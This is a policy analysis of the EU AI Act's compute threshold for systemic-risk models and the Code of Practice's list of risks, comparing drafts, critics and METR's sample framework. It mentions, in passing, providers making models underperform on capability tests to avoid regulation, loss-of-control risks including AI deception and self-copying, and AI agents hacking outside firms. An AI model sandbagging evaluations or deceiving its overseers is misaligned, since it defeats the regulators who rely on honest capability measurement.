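On these figures, if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the new threshold would cover roughly as many models by the end of 2028 as 10^25 FLOP does at the end of 2026, a delay of about two years.

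When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, their ranges contained every actual count, but this was a weak test because they had fitted it to data from the same period. Their totals also differ from the number of models the Act covers, because they include models not offered in the EU and leave out modified models that might count separately.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then estimates the number of smaller runs from the historical pattern. The median forecast is over 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. The forecast falls to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if it booms. Even the low figure is far more than the "handful" that the chairs remembered.

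Whether this is too many depends partly on the regulator's capacity. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. That many people could closely examine a few dozen models, but probably not several hundred. Providers of models well behind the frontier would also have to do the paperwork for risks that are unlikely to be systemic under the Act's definition.

### Why compute is becoming a worse guide

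Training compute measures what went into a model before release, but a model's abilities also depend on how much computing people spend when they use it. This is called inference compute. A system can reason at greater length, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, and a checker can recognise a correct solution, the chance of success in k tries is:

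1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 5% of tries would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries, with no extra training. Repeated trying works well for software, where a program can test each answer, and less well where checking requires a laboratory.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The paper also discusses scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and memory and lets it work in a loop. Scaffolding can turn a modest model into a capable agent without changing the training compute counted under the Act.

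Ansari calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". This is right if "determines" means "fully determines". But a better-trained model usually gains from extra inference compute too, so training compute is still informative about capability.

Distillation also makes training compute a less reliable guide to a model's abilities, since a small model can acquire some of a larger one's abilities with little compute, and the larger model's training doesn't count towards the small model's total. Ansari cites other work on how developers could stay below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or expanding an existing one.

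Better algorithms have the broadest effect. Epoch AI reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At those rates, matching a model that once took 10^25 FLOP would take between 6.7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP three years later. At the lower end, the new model would not meet even the Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model.

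How much this matters depends on the purpose of the upper tier. If the aim is to monitor the newest and strongest models, it's acceptable for models with older capabilities to drop out of the tier. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests this aim. If the aim is to control every model that can give real help with a biological weapon, for example, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, even though it would cover more and more models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, raises this question and leaves it to policymakers. It adds that the same capability can also become less dangerous as society builds up defences.

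### The case for a compute threshold

Erben and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still consider compute the best available measure. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting text. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to benchmark. And a company that cuts its compute to avoid regulation will usually get a weaker model.

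An earlier paper with the same main title, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), also argues that regulators don't need to measure a model's training compute again after every round of fine-tuning. A capability test would have to be repeated, since each round can change the scores.

Defenders' further claim that a compute figure is hard to dispute is only partly true. A large gap between the Commission's two methods of estimating it would be suspicious, but providers supply the inputs for both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU has no independent technical means of checking the reported figures or finding training runs that a company hasn't disclosed. Outsiders can do little better. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put many models on the wrong side of the threshold.

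Erben and colleagues suggest asking cloud companies for records of computing use, looking for models that perform too well for their reported compute, and protecting whistleblowers. They doubt that thorough verification is possible without new legal powers or international agreements.

The strongest defence of the threshold is that it is only a first filter. It doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate a model that the threshold misses and release one that it catches by mistake. The threshold was doing its main job in July 2025, when every frontier model was above it, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). But this defence depends on the Commission using these powers, and the Commission has published no list of designated models. The defence also doesn't help with ESM3, since the Commission can't designate a model that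 isn't general-purpose.

### What could replace it

Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year, aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also discuss a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This is attractive because the number of new models covered each year would stay steady, at about 15 in Kumar and Manning's forecast.

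Under a moving threshold, however, one company's very large training run could release its competitors from their duties. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold at a tenth of that would be 4.6 × 10^25, above Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4 × 10^25). Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out the same month as Grok-3 and was among the best models then available. These estimates are rough, but the Commission would also have only rough information if the company with the largest run kept its compute secret.

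Capability tests would measure what the Act says it cares about. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, propose a basket of benchmarks in knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a statistical technique called principal component analysis can turn the scores into a single measure of general ability. In simplified form, a model would have high-impact capabilities if

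w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ T

where each s is a benchmark score, each w is the weight that the analysis gives it, and T is the result of a reference model chosen by the regulator. A model that did badly on individual benchmarks could skip the rest. In their worked example, Hobbhahn and colleagues used four benchmarks, more than 30 models and GPT-4o as the reference. They recommend updating everything every six months, which seems the minimum: GPT-4o is now far behind the frontier, so keeping it as the reference would catch a great many ordinary models.

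This approach would catch a distilled or unusually efficient model that stays below 10^25 FLOP. It would also keep a model that used a lot of compute but performs poorly out of the higher tier. But it can't definitively classify a model until it has been trained, and a provider might deliberately make its model underperform to stay in the lower tier. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose countermeasures to such underperformance, and they also warn that coding benchmarks are weak evidence of ability in biology. ESM3 would fail most of the benchmarks in the basket because it can't process questions written in ordinary language.

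Counting users would pick out models that are dangerous because they reach many people, but it would miss a weapons-related model with a dozen users. Hacker and colleagues worry that a compute threshold misses smaller systems built deep into critical infrastructure and catches huge ones that society hardly relies on. A user threshold would help with the first problem if it counted people affected as well as account holders, since a model that runs part of a power grid may have very few direct users. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act already allows thresholds to take the number of people affected into account. However, the number is known only after release, when a dangerous model may already have done harm, and nobody can reliably count the users of a model that people run on their own computers.

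A threshold based on a developer's spending would put the duties on the companies best able to afford them. A compute threshold already does this to some extent, as Erben and colleagues note. Epoch AI's list quotes Anthropic's chief executive as putting the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's", for an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. But Epoch AI also expects each dollar of hardware to buy about 1.3 times as much computing every year, so a fixed compute threshold gradually reaches smaller companies. A spending threshold would not reach them for that reason. If it covered all of a company's AI research, it would also be harder to avoid by distilling a large model into a small one. Some US state laws use a related test, the developer's revenue. A spending threshold would miss a small company with a cheap but dangerous model, which is the kind of risk Qureshi and colleagues see in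 specialised biology tools.

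## The drafts of the EU Code of Practice and the dispute over optional risks

Once a model is in the AI Act's upper tier, its provider must assess systemic risks. Article 55 doesn't list these risks, so the Code of Practice had to. The independent experts who wrote the Code published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the main list of risks shrank from six to five and then to four. Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act and many civil society groups protested when the last cut removed discrimination, while the AI company Hugging Face argued that most of the remaining four risks didn't belong on the list.

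### From six risks to four

The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists six types of risk in the draft: offensive cyber capabilities; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The draft put threats to democracy under persuasion and manipulation, along with large-scale disinformation and loss of trust in the media (Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The drafters suggested there might be other risks, such as large-scale invasions of privacy.

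The drafters hadn't decided what to do about child sexual abuse material or about intimate images made or shared without consent. The official feedback form, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), asked participants how the list of risks should treat both, and which other risks to add first. Each answer could have at most 500 characters.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 19 December, folded automated AI research into a broader "loss of human oversight". That left five "selected" systemic risks, all of which signatories had to treat as systemic. Discrimination was still among them, but only if it was illegal and large-scale, as when many organisations base important decisions on the same biased model, and deliberate misuse didn't count. Manipulation explicitly included large-scale election interference.

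A separate list of "additional risks for consideration" covered privacy, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, major accidents, and any other large-scale harm to rights, health, democratic processes or the environment. Signatories promised only to consider these when they looked for further systemic risks.

The drafters also explained how they had chosen the five risks. They started from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), then considered how fast a harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a few people could cause it. They added practical criteria: whether major international documents recognised the risk, whether a model's provider could assess it, and whether existing work showed how. So in December 2024 the drafters believed large-scale discrimination was systemic and that providers could assess it.

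The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published three months later on 11 March, moved discrimination to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration", alongside privacy and abuse images. It also dropped the mention of elections from the definition of manipulation, which now covered distorting people's decisions, especially over several exchanges with a model, in ways likely to cause significant harm on a large scale.

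In the table, "conditional" means that a signatory had to assess the risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Main list | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Main list | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Main list | Compulsory | Compulsory |
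| Manipulation | Main list | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Discrimination | Main list | Compulsory | Conditional |
| Threats to democracy | Main list, under manipulation | Election interference compulsory, others additional | Conditional, unless they amount to harmful manipulation |
| Privacy | Possible addition | Additional | Conditional |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Additional | Conditional |

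Critics called the conditional risks "optional", which is not quite accurate, because under the third draft signatories "shall" select any other systemic risk that meets the two conditions. A company whose own tests showed that its newest model discriminated far more than older ones would have had to assess that risk further. But the company itself would have judged whether the two conditions were met, and the drafters' note refers to additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

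*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) supports the word "optional" with a different note, on risk levels. A signatory had to define measurable levels for the four compulsory risks, including one at which the risk would be unacceptable, but could use looser criteria for the others. A conditional risk could therefore get weaker treatment even after the signatory had accepted that it was systemic.

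### The case for the shorter list

The drafters gave two main reasons in their notes to the third draft. They had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, as the Act's definition requires. They also thought that other rules dealt better with some of the risks they had removed, though these were serious. These rules were the AI Act's own requirements for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the most powerful platforms.

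Both reasons make practical sense. Suppose a frontier model ranks women's job applications below men's as much as models from two years earlier did. Extra duties for frontier models would miss most of the problem, because employers could go on using the older models. The harm also occurs in a particular hiring tool, whose maker knows what the tool is for and can test it on real applications. The model's provider may not know what the tool is for or have real applications to test it on.

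The drafters also wrote that the assessment rules could cover more risks later, so that the Code wouldn't commit to too small a set while so much was uncertain. They required each signatory to record its selection of risks in the report on its model, which would at least let the AI Office see which risks a company had left out.

### The critics' case

On 25 March 2025, the news service MLex reported on a letter from eight of the Act's negotiators to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations for the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who represented the Council. The seven negotiators from the Parliament came from four political groups.

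The negotiators argued that the drafters had confused the question of which models enter the upper tier with the question of which risks their providers must assess. A model enters the tier because of its capability or, in some cases, its reach. Its provider must then assess all the systemic risks it poses, including those to fundamental rights and democracy, whether or not they come from advanced capabilities. The negotiators compared this with the Digital Services Act, under which the largest platforms must assess a fixed range of risks once the Commission has designated them. They added that, under EU case law, only the legislature can decide the essential rules of a law, so a voluntary code can't narrow them.

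The negotiators worried mainly that the provider of a widely used model could severely damage democracy, by adopting extreme positions or making foreign interference easier, without ever having to examine that risk.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, makes a more detailed legal argument. In CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), it objects that the drafters added a second hurdle: a model must qualify for the upper tier, and then each risk must also relate to its high-impact capabilities. CDT finds this hard to square with other parts of the Act:

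- Recital 111 calls for thresholds that are strong predictors of a model's systemic risk, which suggests that crossing the threshold is enough to raise concern.
- Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents, and these include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.
- The Commission may write its own rules if technical standards neglect fundamental rights, so it would be odd for the Code to neglect them.

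The point about incidents is the strongest, because it seems strange to make a provider report a breach of fundamental rights after it happens but not look for the danger beforehand. Requiring one without the other is still consistent, since a provider can report an unexpected incident of a kind it had no duty to study in advance.

In the joint letter *Civil society's urgent warning*, 5Rights Foundation, Ada Lovelace Institute, Avaaz Foundation and others (2025) feared that making some risks optional would lead companies to study only the harms they chose instead of investigating a wide range. Outside assessors would then examine only those chosen risks, and companies building on the model would learn little about the rest. The signatories also argued that the Code would be a poor basis for future technical standards if it mentioned fundamental rights only for information.

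The three groups of critics had ties to one another. CDT's European office and Harris both signed the joint letter, and Caroli had worked for Benifei while the Act was under negotiation. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence about the law than the number of documents might suggest.

### What the definition and the recital support

Article 3(65) begins with the disputed condition that a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Fundamental rights and society come later, in a phrase about how a risk can have a significant impact on the EU market. The "or" in that phrase makes a model's reach an alternative to its negative effects, not to capability. The negotiators quoted the later phrase without the opening condition. Whatever they remember intending, they agreed to that condition, so the drafters were right that a harm to fundamental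 rights isn't systemic merely because an upper-tier model causes it.

However, the definition applies the same condition to every risk, so it gives no reason to presume that cyberattacks meet the condition and discrimination doesn't. The drafters needed evidence for that difference, but their note on the shorter list contains no such evidence.

The third draft also differs slightly from the Act in its wording. The Act refers to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models in general, whereas the draft refers to those of the signatory's own model. This matters for a model that enters the upper tier because of its reach. Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors give the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek, R1 took too little compute to cross the threshold, but the Commission could designate it on other criteria, including its number of users. If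 such a model had no high-impact capabilities, no risk could be specific to them. Its provider would then have no reason to select any of the conditional risks, even though the Commission had designated the model because it affected so many people. The Act already has some of this tension, and the draft made it worse.

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues go too far, though, when they say that DeepSeek could have signed the Code and ignored bias and disinformation altogether. Under the preamble to the European Commission's third draft, the absence of a specific measure "does not absolve" providers from assessing systemic risks. If bias in R1 was systemic under the Act, DeepSeek would still have had to deal with it.

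Recital 110 gives the critics more support, since it mentions discrimination, privacy and threats to democracy, and gives weight to a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors report that the legislators took the recital almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. The Hiroshima text lists matters that deserve attention, whether or not they are specific to frontier models, which helps explain why the recital fits the definition so badly.

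A recital can't delete one of an article's conditions, however. The most natural way to reconcile the two is that any harm in the recital may be systemic, and that each must pass the test of specificity. On the reading that Hacker and colleagues consider correct, a harm passes if it is markedly more likely or more severe with the most advanced models. The disputed risks then come out differently:

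- **Threats to democracy** have a good claim. Persuasion is itself a capability, so the reasons for keeping manipulation on the compulsory list also apply to a model that can run a sophisticated election campaign.
- **Discrimination** has some claim. CDT cites research in which larger models were more prejudiced against African-American English, even though they understood it better. This is direct evidence that a bias can grow with scale, but it concerns one dialect.
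- **Privacy** divides in two. Models of many sizes can repeat personal data from their training material. Working out private facts about a person from scattered information is more likely to depend on capability.
- **Abuse images** have the weakest claim. "Nudifying" apps don't need a frontier model, and the joint letter itself quotes an international report that these harms are "already well established".

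The drafters could therefore have kept election interference, and perhaps discrimination, on the compulsory list under their own reading of the Act, but the critics would have needed a different reading to add child sexual abuse material.

### Whether other laws fill the gap

The definition contains no exception for risks that other laws cover. Cyberattacks are already crimes and governments already control materials for nuclear weapons, yet the drafters kept both risks on the list. Their second reason is therefore an argument about good policy, and it depends on how much the other laws achieve. CDT finds gaps in all of them:

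- The AI Act's main rules on fundamental rights apply to high-risk AI systems, and a product built on a systemic-risk model may not be high-risk. If it is, its maker has to manage only those risks that it can reduce by changing the product or giving users better information. A bias inside the underlying model may be beyond its control.
- The GDPR can apply to a model that contains personal data, but regulators have to decide this case by case, and companies have considerable freedom in choosing safeguards.
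- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that only sells access to a model isn't covered.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to a few designated companies and includes no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.

CDT also points out that the third draft required providers to document how they looked for bias and unsuitable training data, but not to share that documentation with companies that build on the model. Those companies would have had to find and fix problems without that information.

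Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared a general-purpose model to a car engine, for which regulators set standards instead of separately certifying every vehicle that uses it. The comparison suits defects in training data. Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors mention LAION-5B, an image dataset that contained child sexual abuse material. Outside researchers could discover this only because the dataset was open. When a company keeps its data secret, nobody else can check or clean it. Abuse images therefore present one of the strongest practical cases for a duty on the model's provider, although they fit the definition least well.

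The comparison is less convincing for discrimination. Whether a model's tendencies lead to illegal discrimination depends on who uses it and for what, since the same model can write poems or sort job applications. A provider can test for bias in common uses, but it can't foresee every use. It would make more sense for providers and users to share responsibility than for either to bear it alone.

### Hugging Face's objection

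Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and datasets, many of them open, thought that the drafters had chosen the wrong risks from the start. In *EU AI Act* (2024), its response to the first draft, the company says that only two of the six listed risks, cyber offence and discrimination, rested on specific accounts of how harm would occur. It calls loss of control "speculative" and doubts that anyone can measure a model's power to manipulate without knowing where people will use it. It adds that automated AI research might make other risks worse but isn't a harm in itself.

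Hugging Face believes the list missed the most likely source of large-scale harm: ordinary failure in systems that everyone relies on. Faulty AI-written code could cause an outage like the one in 2024 from a defective update by the security firm CrowdStrike. People could be wrongly denied unemployment benefits if a model summarises their histories badly. Providers can reduce such risks by documenting a model's limits and giving other companies enough access to test it for their own purposes.

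Hugging Face proposed three alternative risk categories: unsuitable use of AI in critical settings, threats to information security, and abuse that AI makes possible on a much larger scale. Independent researchers would lead the work on each, and providers would supply information and apply the findings. Hugging Face argued that this shared research would cost small developers less than doing everything themselves.

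Hugging Face still saw the compulsory list as a fundamental problem in the third draft. In *EU AI Act* (2025), the company accepted keeping cyber offence on that list but asked the drafters to move weapons, manipulation and loss of control to the conditional list, at least until a review two years later. It argued that without agreed scientific methods, no developer could show that it had assessed these risks properly. A large company could produce tests that looked relevant, but a small or open developer would have to rely on shared research that didn't yet exist. Hugging Face also doubted that only 5 to 15 companies would be affected, as the drafters expected, because small teams were increasingly matching the best models.

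The worry about small developers is reasonable, but the third draft partly addressed it. For example, a small firm that couldn't meet the required scientific standard in its tests could agree on an alternative with the AI Office. Few small firms can afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP anyway, although the Commission could designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

Hugging Face's argument from lack of evidence is weaker. The Act's definition of risk allows for unlikely catastrophes, and requiring tests for a danger produces some of the evidence that Hugging Face found lacking. Its description of loss of control as closer to "a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard is harder to defend now that companies' own AI agents have hacked outside firms.

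Hugging Face and the civil society groups agreed that the drafters were neglecting harms that were already happening, but the civil society groups wanted a longer compulsory list and Hugging Face wanted a shorter one.

### The large providers

The largest AI companies said much less in public about the choice of risks. Answers to the official survey on the first draft were confidential, and the companies could speak to the AI Office directly in workshops reserved for providers. CSIS reported that providers made up only 4% of participants at the first plenary meeting, but it expected the most important discussions to take place in these workshops. It also predicted that providers would object to burdensome or unworkable measures and to the exposure of trade secrets.

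The companies' published safety frameworks suggest their priorities. According to the joint letter, all but one of the industry frameworks the drafters cited failed to deal meaningfully with human rights or child sexual abuse material, and those of Meta and Google left out bias. The letter quotes the drafters' aim to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on what many companies already did. Hugging Face had similarly complained that the first draft favoured risks large developers had already chosen to study.

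Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors conclude that the drafters were giving in to corporate pressure. They report that a participant at a March 2025 workshop spoke of reducing the demands on companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. The remark is suggestive, but the participant is anonymous. There is also a more innocent explanation for the resemblance between the Code and the companies' frameworks. The drafters had looked for risks that providers already knew how to assess, and companies had done most of their assessment work on the risks in their own frameworks.

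Despite the shorter list, Meta refused to sign the final Code because of concerns about innovation, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes. The final text kept the same four compulsory risks but required signatories to consider a wider range of harms, including those to fundamental rights and democratic processes, when deciding what else to assess.

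## The final Code: four specified risks and all the others

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the final safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (July 2025), treats a risk as systemic if it is on a fixed list of four or if the signatory identifies it as systemic in its own search under Measure 2.1. The duties are nearly the same in both cases, so the main practical difference is who decides that a risk is systemic.

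### The four specified risks

Appendix 1.4 defines them roughly as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by making them much easier for malicious people to develop, obtain or use.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include aims that differ from what people intended, deception, self-copying, and a model that creates or improves other AI on its own.
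- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding software flaws, writing code to exploit them or running many attacks at once.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised messages aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The definitions of the weapons risk and cyber offence both mention "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the harm they can do. Both risks therefore depend on how much the model adds to what those actors could already do. This fits the view that a risk is systemic if it is markedly greater with the most advanced models. The definition of loss of control contains no such comparison.

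Harmful manipulation is the only one of the four risks whose definition mentions fundamental rights or democratic processes. The third draft had dropped elections from it, so the final wording is a small gain for that draft's critics. But the definition covers only "strategic" distortion. That would include a campaign that uses a model to frighten members of a religious minority out of voting, but not a hiring tool that marks down the same people or a chatbot that mistakenly gives voters the wrong polling date.

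A signatory can't leave out any of the four specified risks as irrelevant to its model, but it can study some less closely than others, because a recital of the Code calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. For example, the maker of a large video generator must still treat cyber offence as an identified risk, though a fairly short analysis might be enough to show that the risk is acceptable.

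### The search for other risks

The second route has three steps. The signatory first compiles a list of risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. They must belong to one or more of five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 gives examples that signatories "will draw upon":

- major accidents, and harm to critical infrastructure or economic security
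- harm to public mental health, the environment or the welfare of animals and other non-humans
- harm to free expression, non-discrimination, privacy or democratic processes
- concentration of power
- illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent

This is firmer than the third draft's "for potential consideration". The signatory must also consider incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office can therefore make every signatory consider a risk by publishing evidence about it, but it can't make them agree in this way that the risk is systemic.

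In the second step, the signatory analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list. The Code gives three "essential" characteristics, which simply repeat the conditions in the Act's definition: specificity to high-impact capabilities, a significant impact on the EU market, and spread at scale across the value chain. It adds six "contributing" characteristics:

1. The risk grows with a model's capabilities, or may emerge at the frontier.
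2. It grows with the model's reach.
3. It can materialise quickly, perhaps before anyone can respond.
4. It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
5. Its effects are permanent or very hard to undo.
6. A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code gives no weights for the contributing characteristics and sets no minimum number. The word "essential" implies that a risk must have all three essential characteristics. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reads the test this way for privacy risks, but adds that it remains quite uncertain whether the Act's own conditions must all be met.

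The final text drops the third draft's reference to the signatory's own model, so the Code's test is no longer narrower than the Act's. CDT objected to tying each risk to high-impact capabilities at all, and that objection still applies.

Appendix 1.3 lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (things a model tends to do) and 13 other factors as sources of risk. The other factors include access to tools, the number of users and how easily someone can remove the safeguards. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos called these lists "pretty state-of-the-art" and said he had never seen such good ones.

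Discrimination can be specific to high-impact capabilities, even though the Code lists "discriminatory bias" as a propensity. A signatory might argue that a propensity is not a capability, but that argument would also exclude much of loss of control, since misalignment with human intent is on the same list. The drafters can't have meant to exclude that. They also listed the ability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" as a capability.

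Finally, the signatory decides which of the risks are systemic. If in doubt, it must interpret the lists in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm. Under the Code's precautionary principle, it should also project current trends in adoption and research. For example, a signatory that expects its customers to hand over their hiring to the model next year should take that use into account now.

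### What changes once a risk is on the list

| | Specified risk | Other systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it is systemic | The Code's drafters, for all models | The signatory, for each model |
| Measurable risk levels | Always | Unless they are unsuitable for the risk |
| Other acceptance criteria instead | Never | If risk levels are unsuitable |
| Forecast of when a model will exceed the highest level reached so far | Always | Only if the risk has levels |
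| Scenarios, model evaluations, risk modelling, estimates and monitoring | Yes | Yes |
| External evaluation by default | Yes | Yes |
| No release or further development while the risk is unacceptable | Yes | Yes |

Measure 4.1 sets different acceptance criteria for specified risks and for all others. For a specified risk, signatories must use risk levels. These must be measurable and refer to capabilities, though they can also include propensities or estimates of risk, and at least one level must be higher than any the model has reached. For any other risk, signatories may use "other appropriate" criteria if levels don't suit the risk, and the Code doesn't require these criteria to be measurable.

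For risks with defined levels, Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached. Signatories don't have to make this forecast for risks with looser criteria.

### Cyber offence, from scenario to decision

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary company. The framework draws mainly on the Code but is not guaranteed to satisfy all of it. It helps show how a company might assess cyber offence. The test results and damage figures below are invented.

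The company starts by writing scenarios, as Measure 2.2 requires. In one of METR's scenarios, an AI system maps the networks of a power grid, finds flaws in them and times attacks on several substations, leaving major cities without power for more than a week. The company chooses how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. Its choices affect the tests, because it must try at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as the attackers in its scenarios could. A company that imagines a lone amateur can stop trying much earlier than one that imagines a well-funded criminal gang.

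The company then evaluates the model. The evaluations must be state-of-the-art and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but the company picks the tests. METR suggests Cybench and CVE-Bench, two collections of hacking tasks, and warns that there is no clear way to translate benchmark scores into real-world harm. Suppose the model solves half of the challenges that take a human expert three hours.

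The company then estimates the probability and severity of harm. It might put the chance of a major attack at 2–5% a year and the damage at €1–10 billion, which gives an expected annual cost of €20–500 million, a 25-fold range. The Code also allows estimates in words alone, such as a probability of "unlikely" and an impact of "high", which would hide how uncertain the company is.

Last, the company compares the model with the risk levels it has set. METR's sample level is a 50% success rate on offensive challenges that take a median expert eight hours. A model that reaches that rate only on three-hour challenges is below the level. But the company must add a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that might fail, and the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. The model passes if the company divides the eight-hour limit by two,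 to four hours, but fails if it divides by three, to two hours and 40 minutes.

Reaching the level wouldn't necessarily rule out release. In METR's sample, the company would need strong protection against theft before developing such a model. Before release, it would need identity checks for users who want the advanced hacking abilities, monitoring for misuse, and training and filters to block harmful answers. Anthropic already runs a programme in which security professionals apply for access to restricted abilities. A company whose model reached the level would also have to define a higher one that the model hadn't reached. METR wrote its sample in August 2025, so a company with one of today's best models would probably need that higher level already.

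The company must therefore assess and measure the risk of cyber offence, but it chooses how much of that risk to accept. CSET considers this a weakness, partly offset by the duty to set the criteria in advance, which stops a company from relaxing them when it wants to release a model. That protection is limited because a company can update its framework, though it must record how and why it did so and give the AI Office the new version unredacted.

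METR's sample also shows how much latitude the Code leaves within a specified risk. Its level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons leaves out radiological weapons, because METR expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons, because the materials are so hard to get. The Code's definition includes both. For harmful manipulation, METR left the level blank and noted that somebody should define a measurable one. The Code requires every signatory to set such a level, but apparently even specialists didn't have one ready.

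### Large-scale discrimination, from search to decision

The same company must consider discrimination in its search, because non-discrimination is one of the examples in Appendix 1.1. Suppose it tests the model on pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and the model marks down the one with a minority name in 8% of pairs. A model from two years ago gets the same result. The company could conclude that the risk is no greater at the frontier and so isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. It would then describe its search in its report to the AI Office and stop, with no scenarios, risk estimate, acceptance criteria or outside evaluation.

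A more careful company might reach the opposite conclusion from the same results. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an AI agent could manage an entire recruitment process, filtering candidates and choosing how to assess them, with little human involvement. Suppose recruiters who used the old model noticed and corrected half of its mistakes, so that 4% of minority applicants lost out. If the new model runs the process unchecked, 8% lose out. The harm doubles with no change in the bias because the new model can work autonomously, and autonomy is one of the capabilities in Appendix 1.3.

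The second analysis is better, because the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, not by the error rate in a test. But the Code lets the company choose which analysis to use, which older models to compare, and how large a difference has to be to count.

The other two essential characteristics are easier to establish here, because unfair hiring directly affects who gets work and thousands of employers may use the same model.

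Once the company accepts that the risk is systemic, it has to go through the same steps as for cyber offence:

1. **Scenario:** employers across a whole sector leave the first round of selection to agents built on the model. People from one minority keep getting rejected, without knowing why.
2. **Evaluation:** the company sends matched applications for many occupations in several EU languages, and has the model run the whole process instead of ranking two CVs.
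3. **Estimate:** it might settle on "probability: likely" and "impact: high".
4. **Acceptance:** it decides how large a disadvantage is acceptable, adds a safety margin and, if the model exceeds the limit, fixes the problem before going ahead.

The company has extra freedom at the acceptance step. It could set a measurable limit, such as a maximum gap of two percentage points between the selection rates of equally qualified groups. It could also argue that risk levels are unsuitable, because they must refer to capabilities and a tendency to discriminate doesn't fit that format well. It could then adopt a criterion such as "no unjustified disadvantage in common uses". The AI Office could object that this criterion isn't "appropriate", but it would have no number to check. METR's sample is stricter than the Code here because it calls for risk levels for every risk the company selects.

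### How critics and defenders judged the compromise

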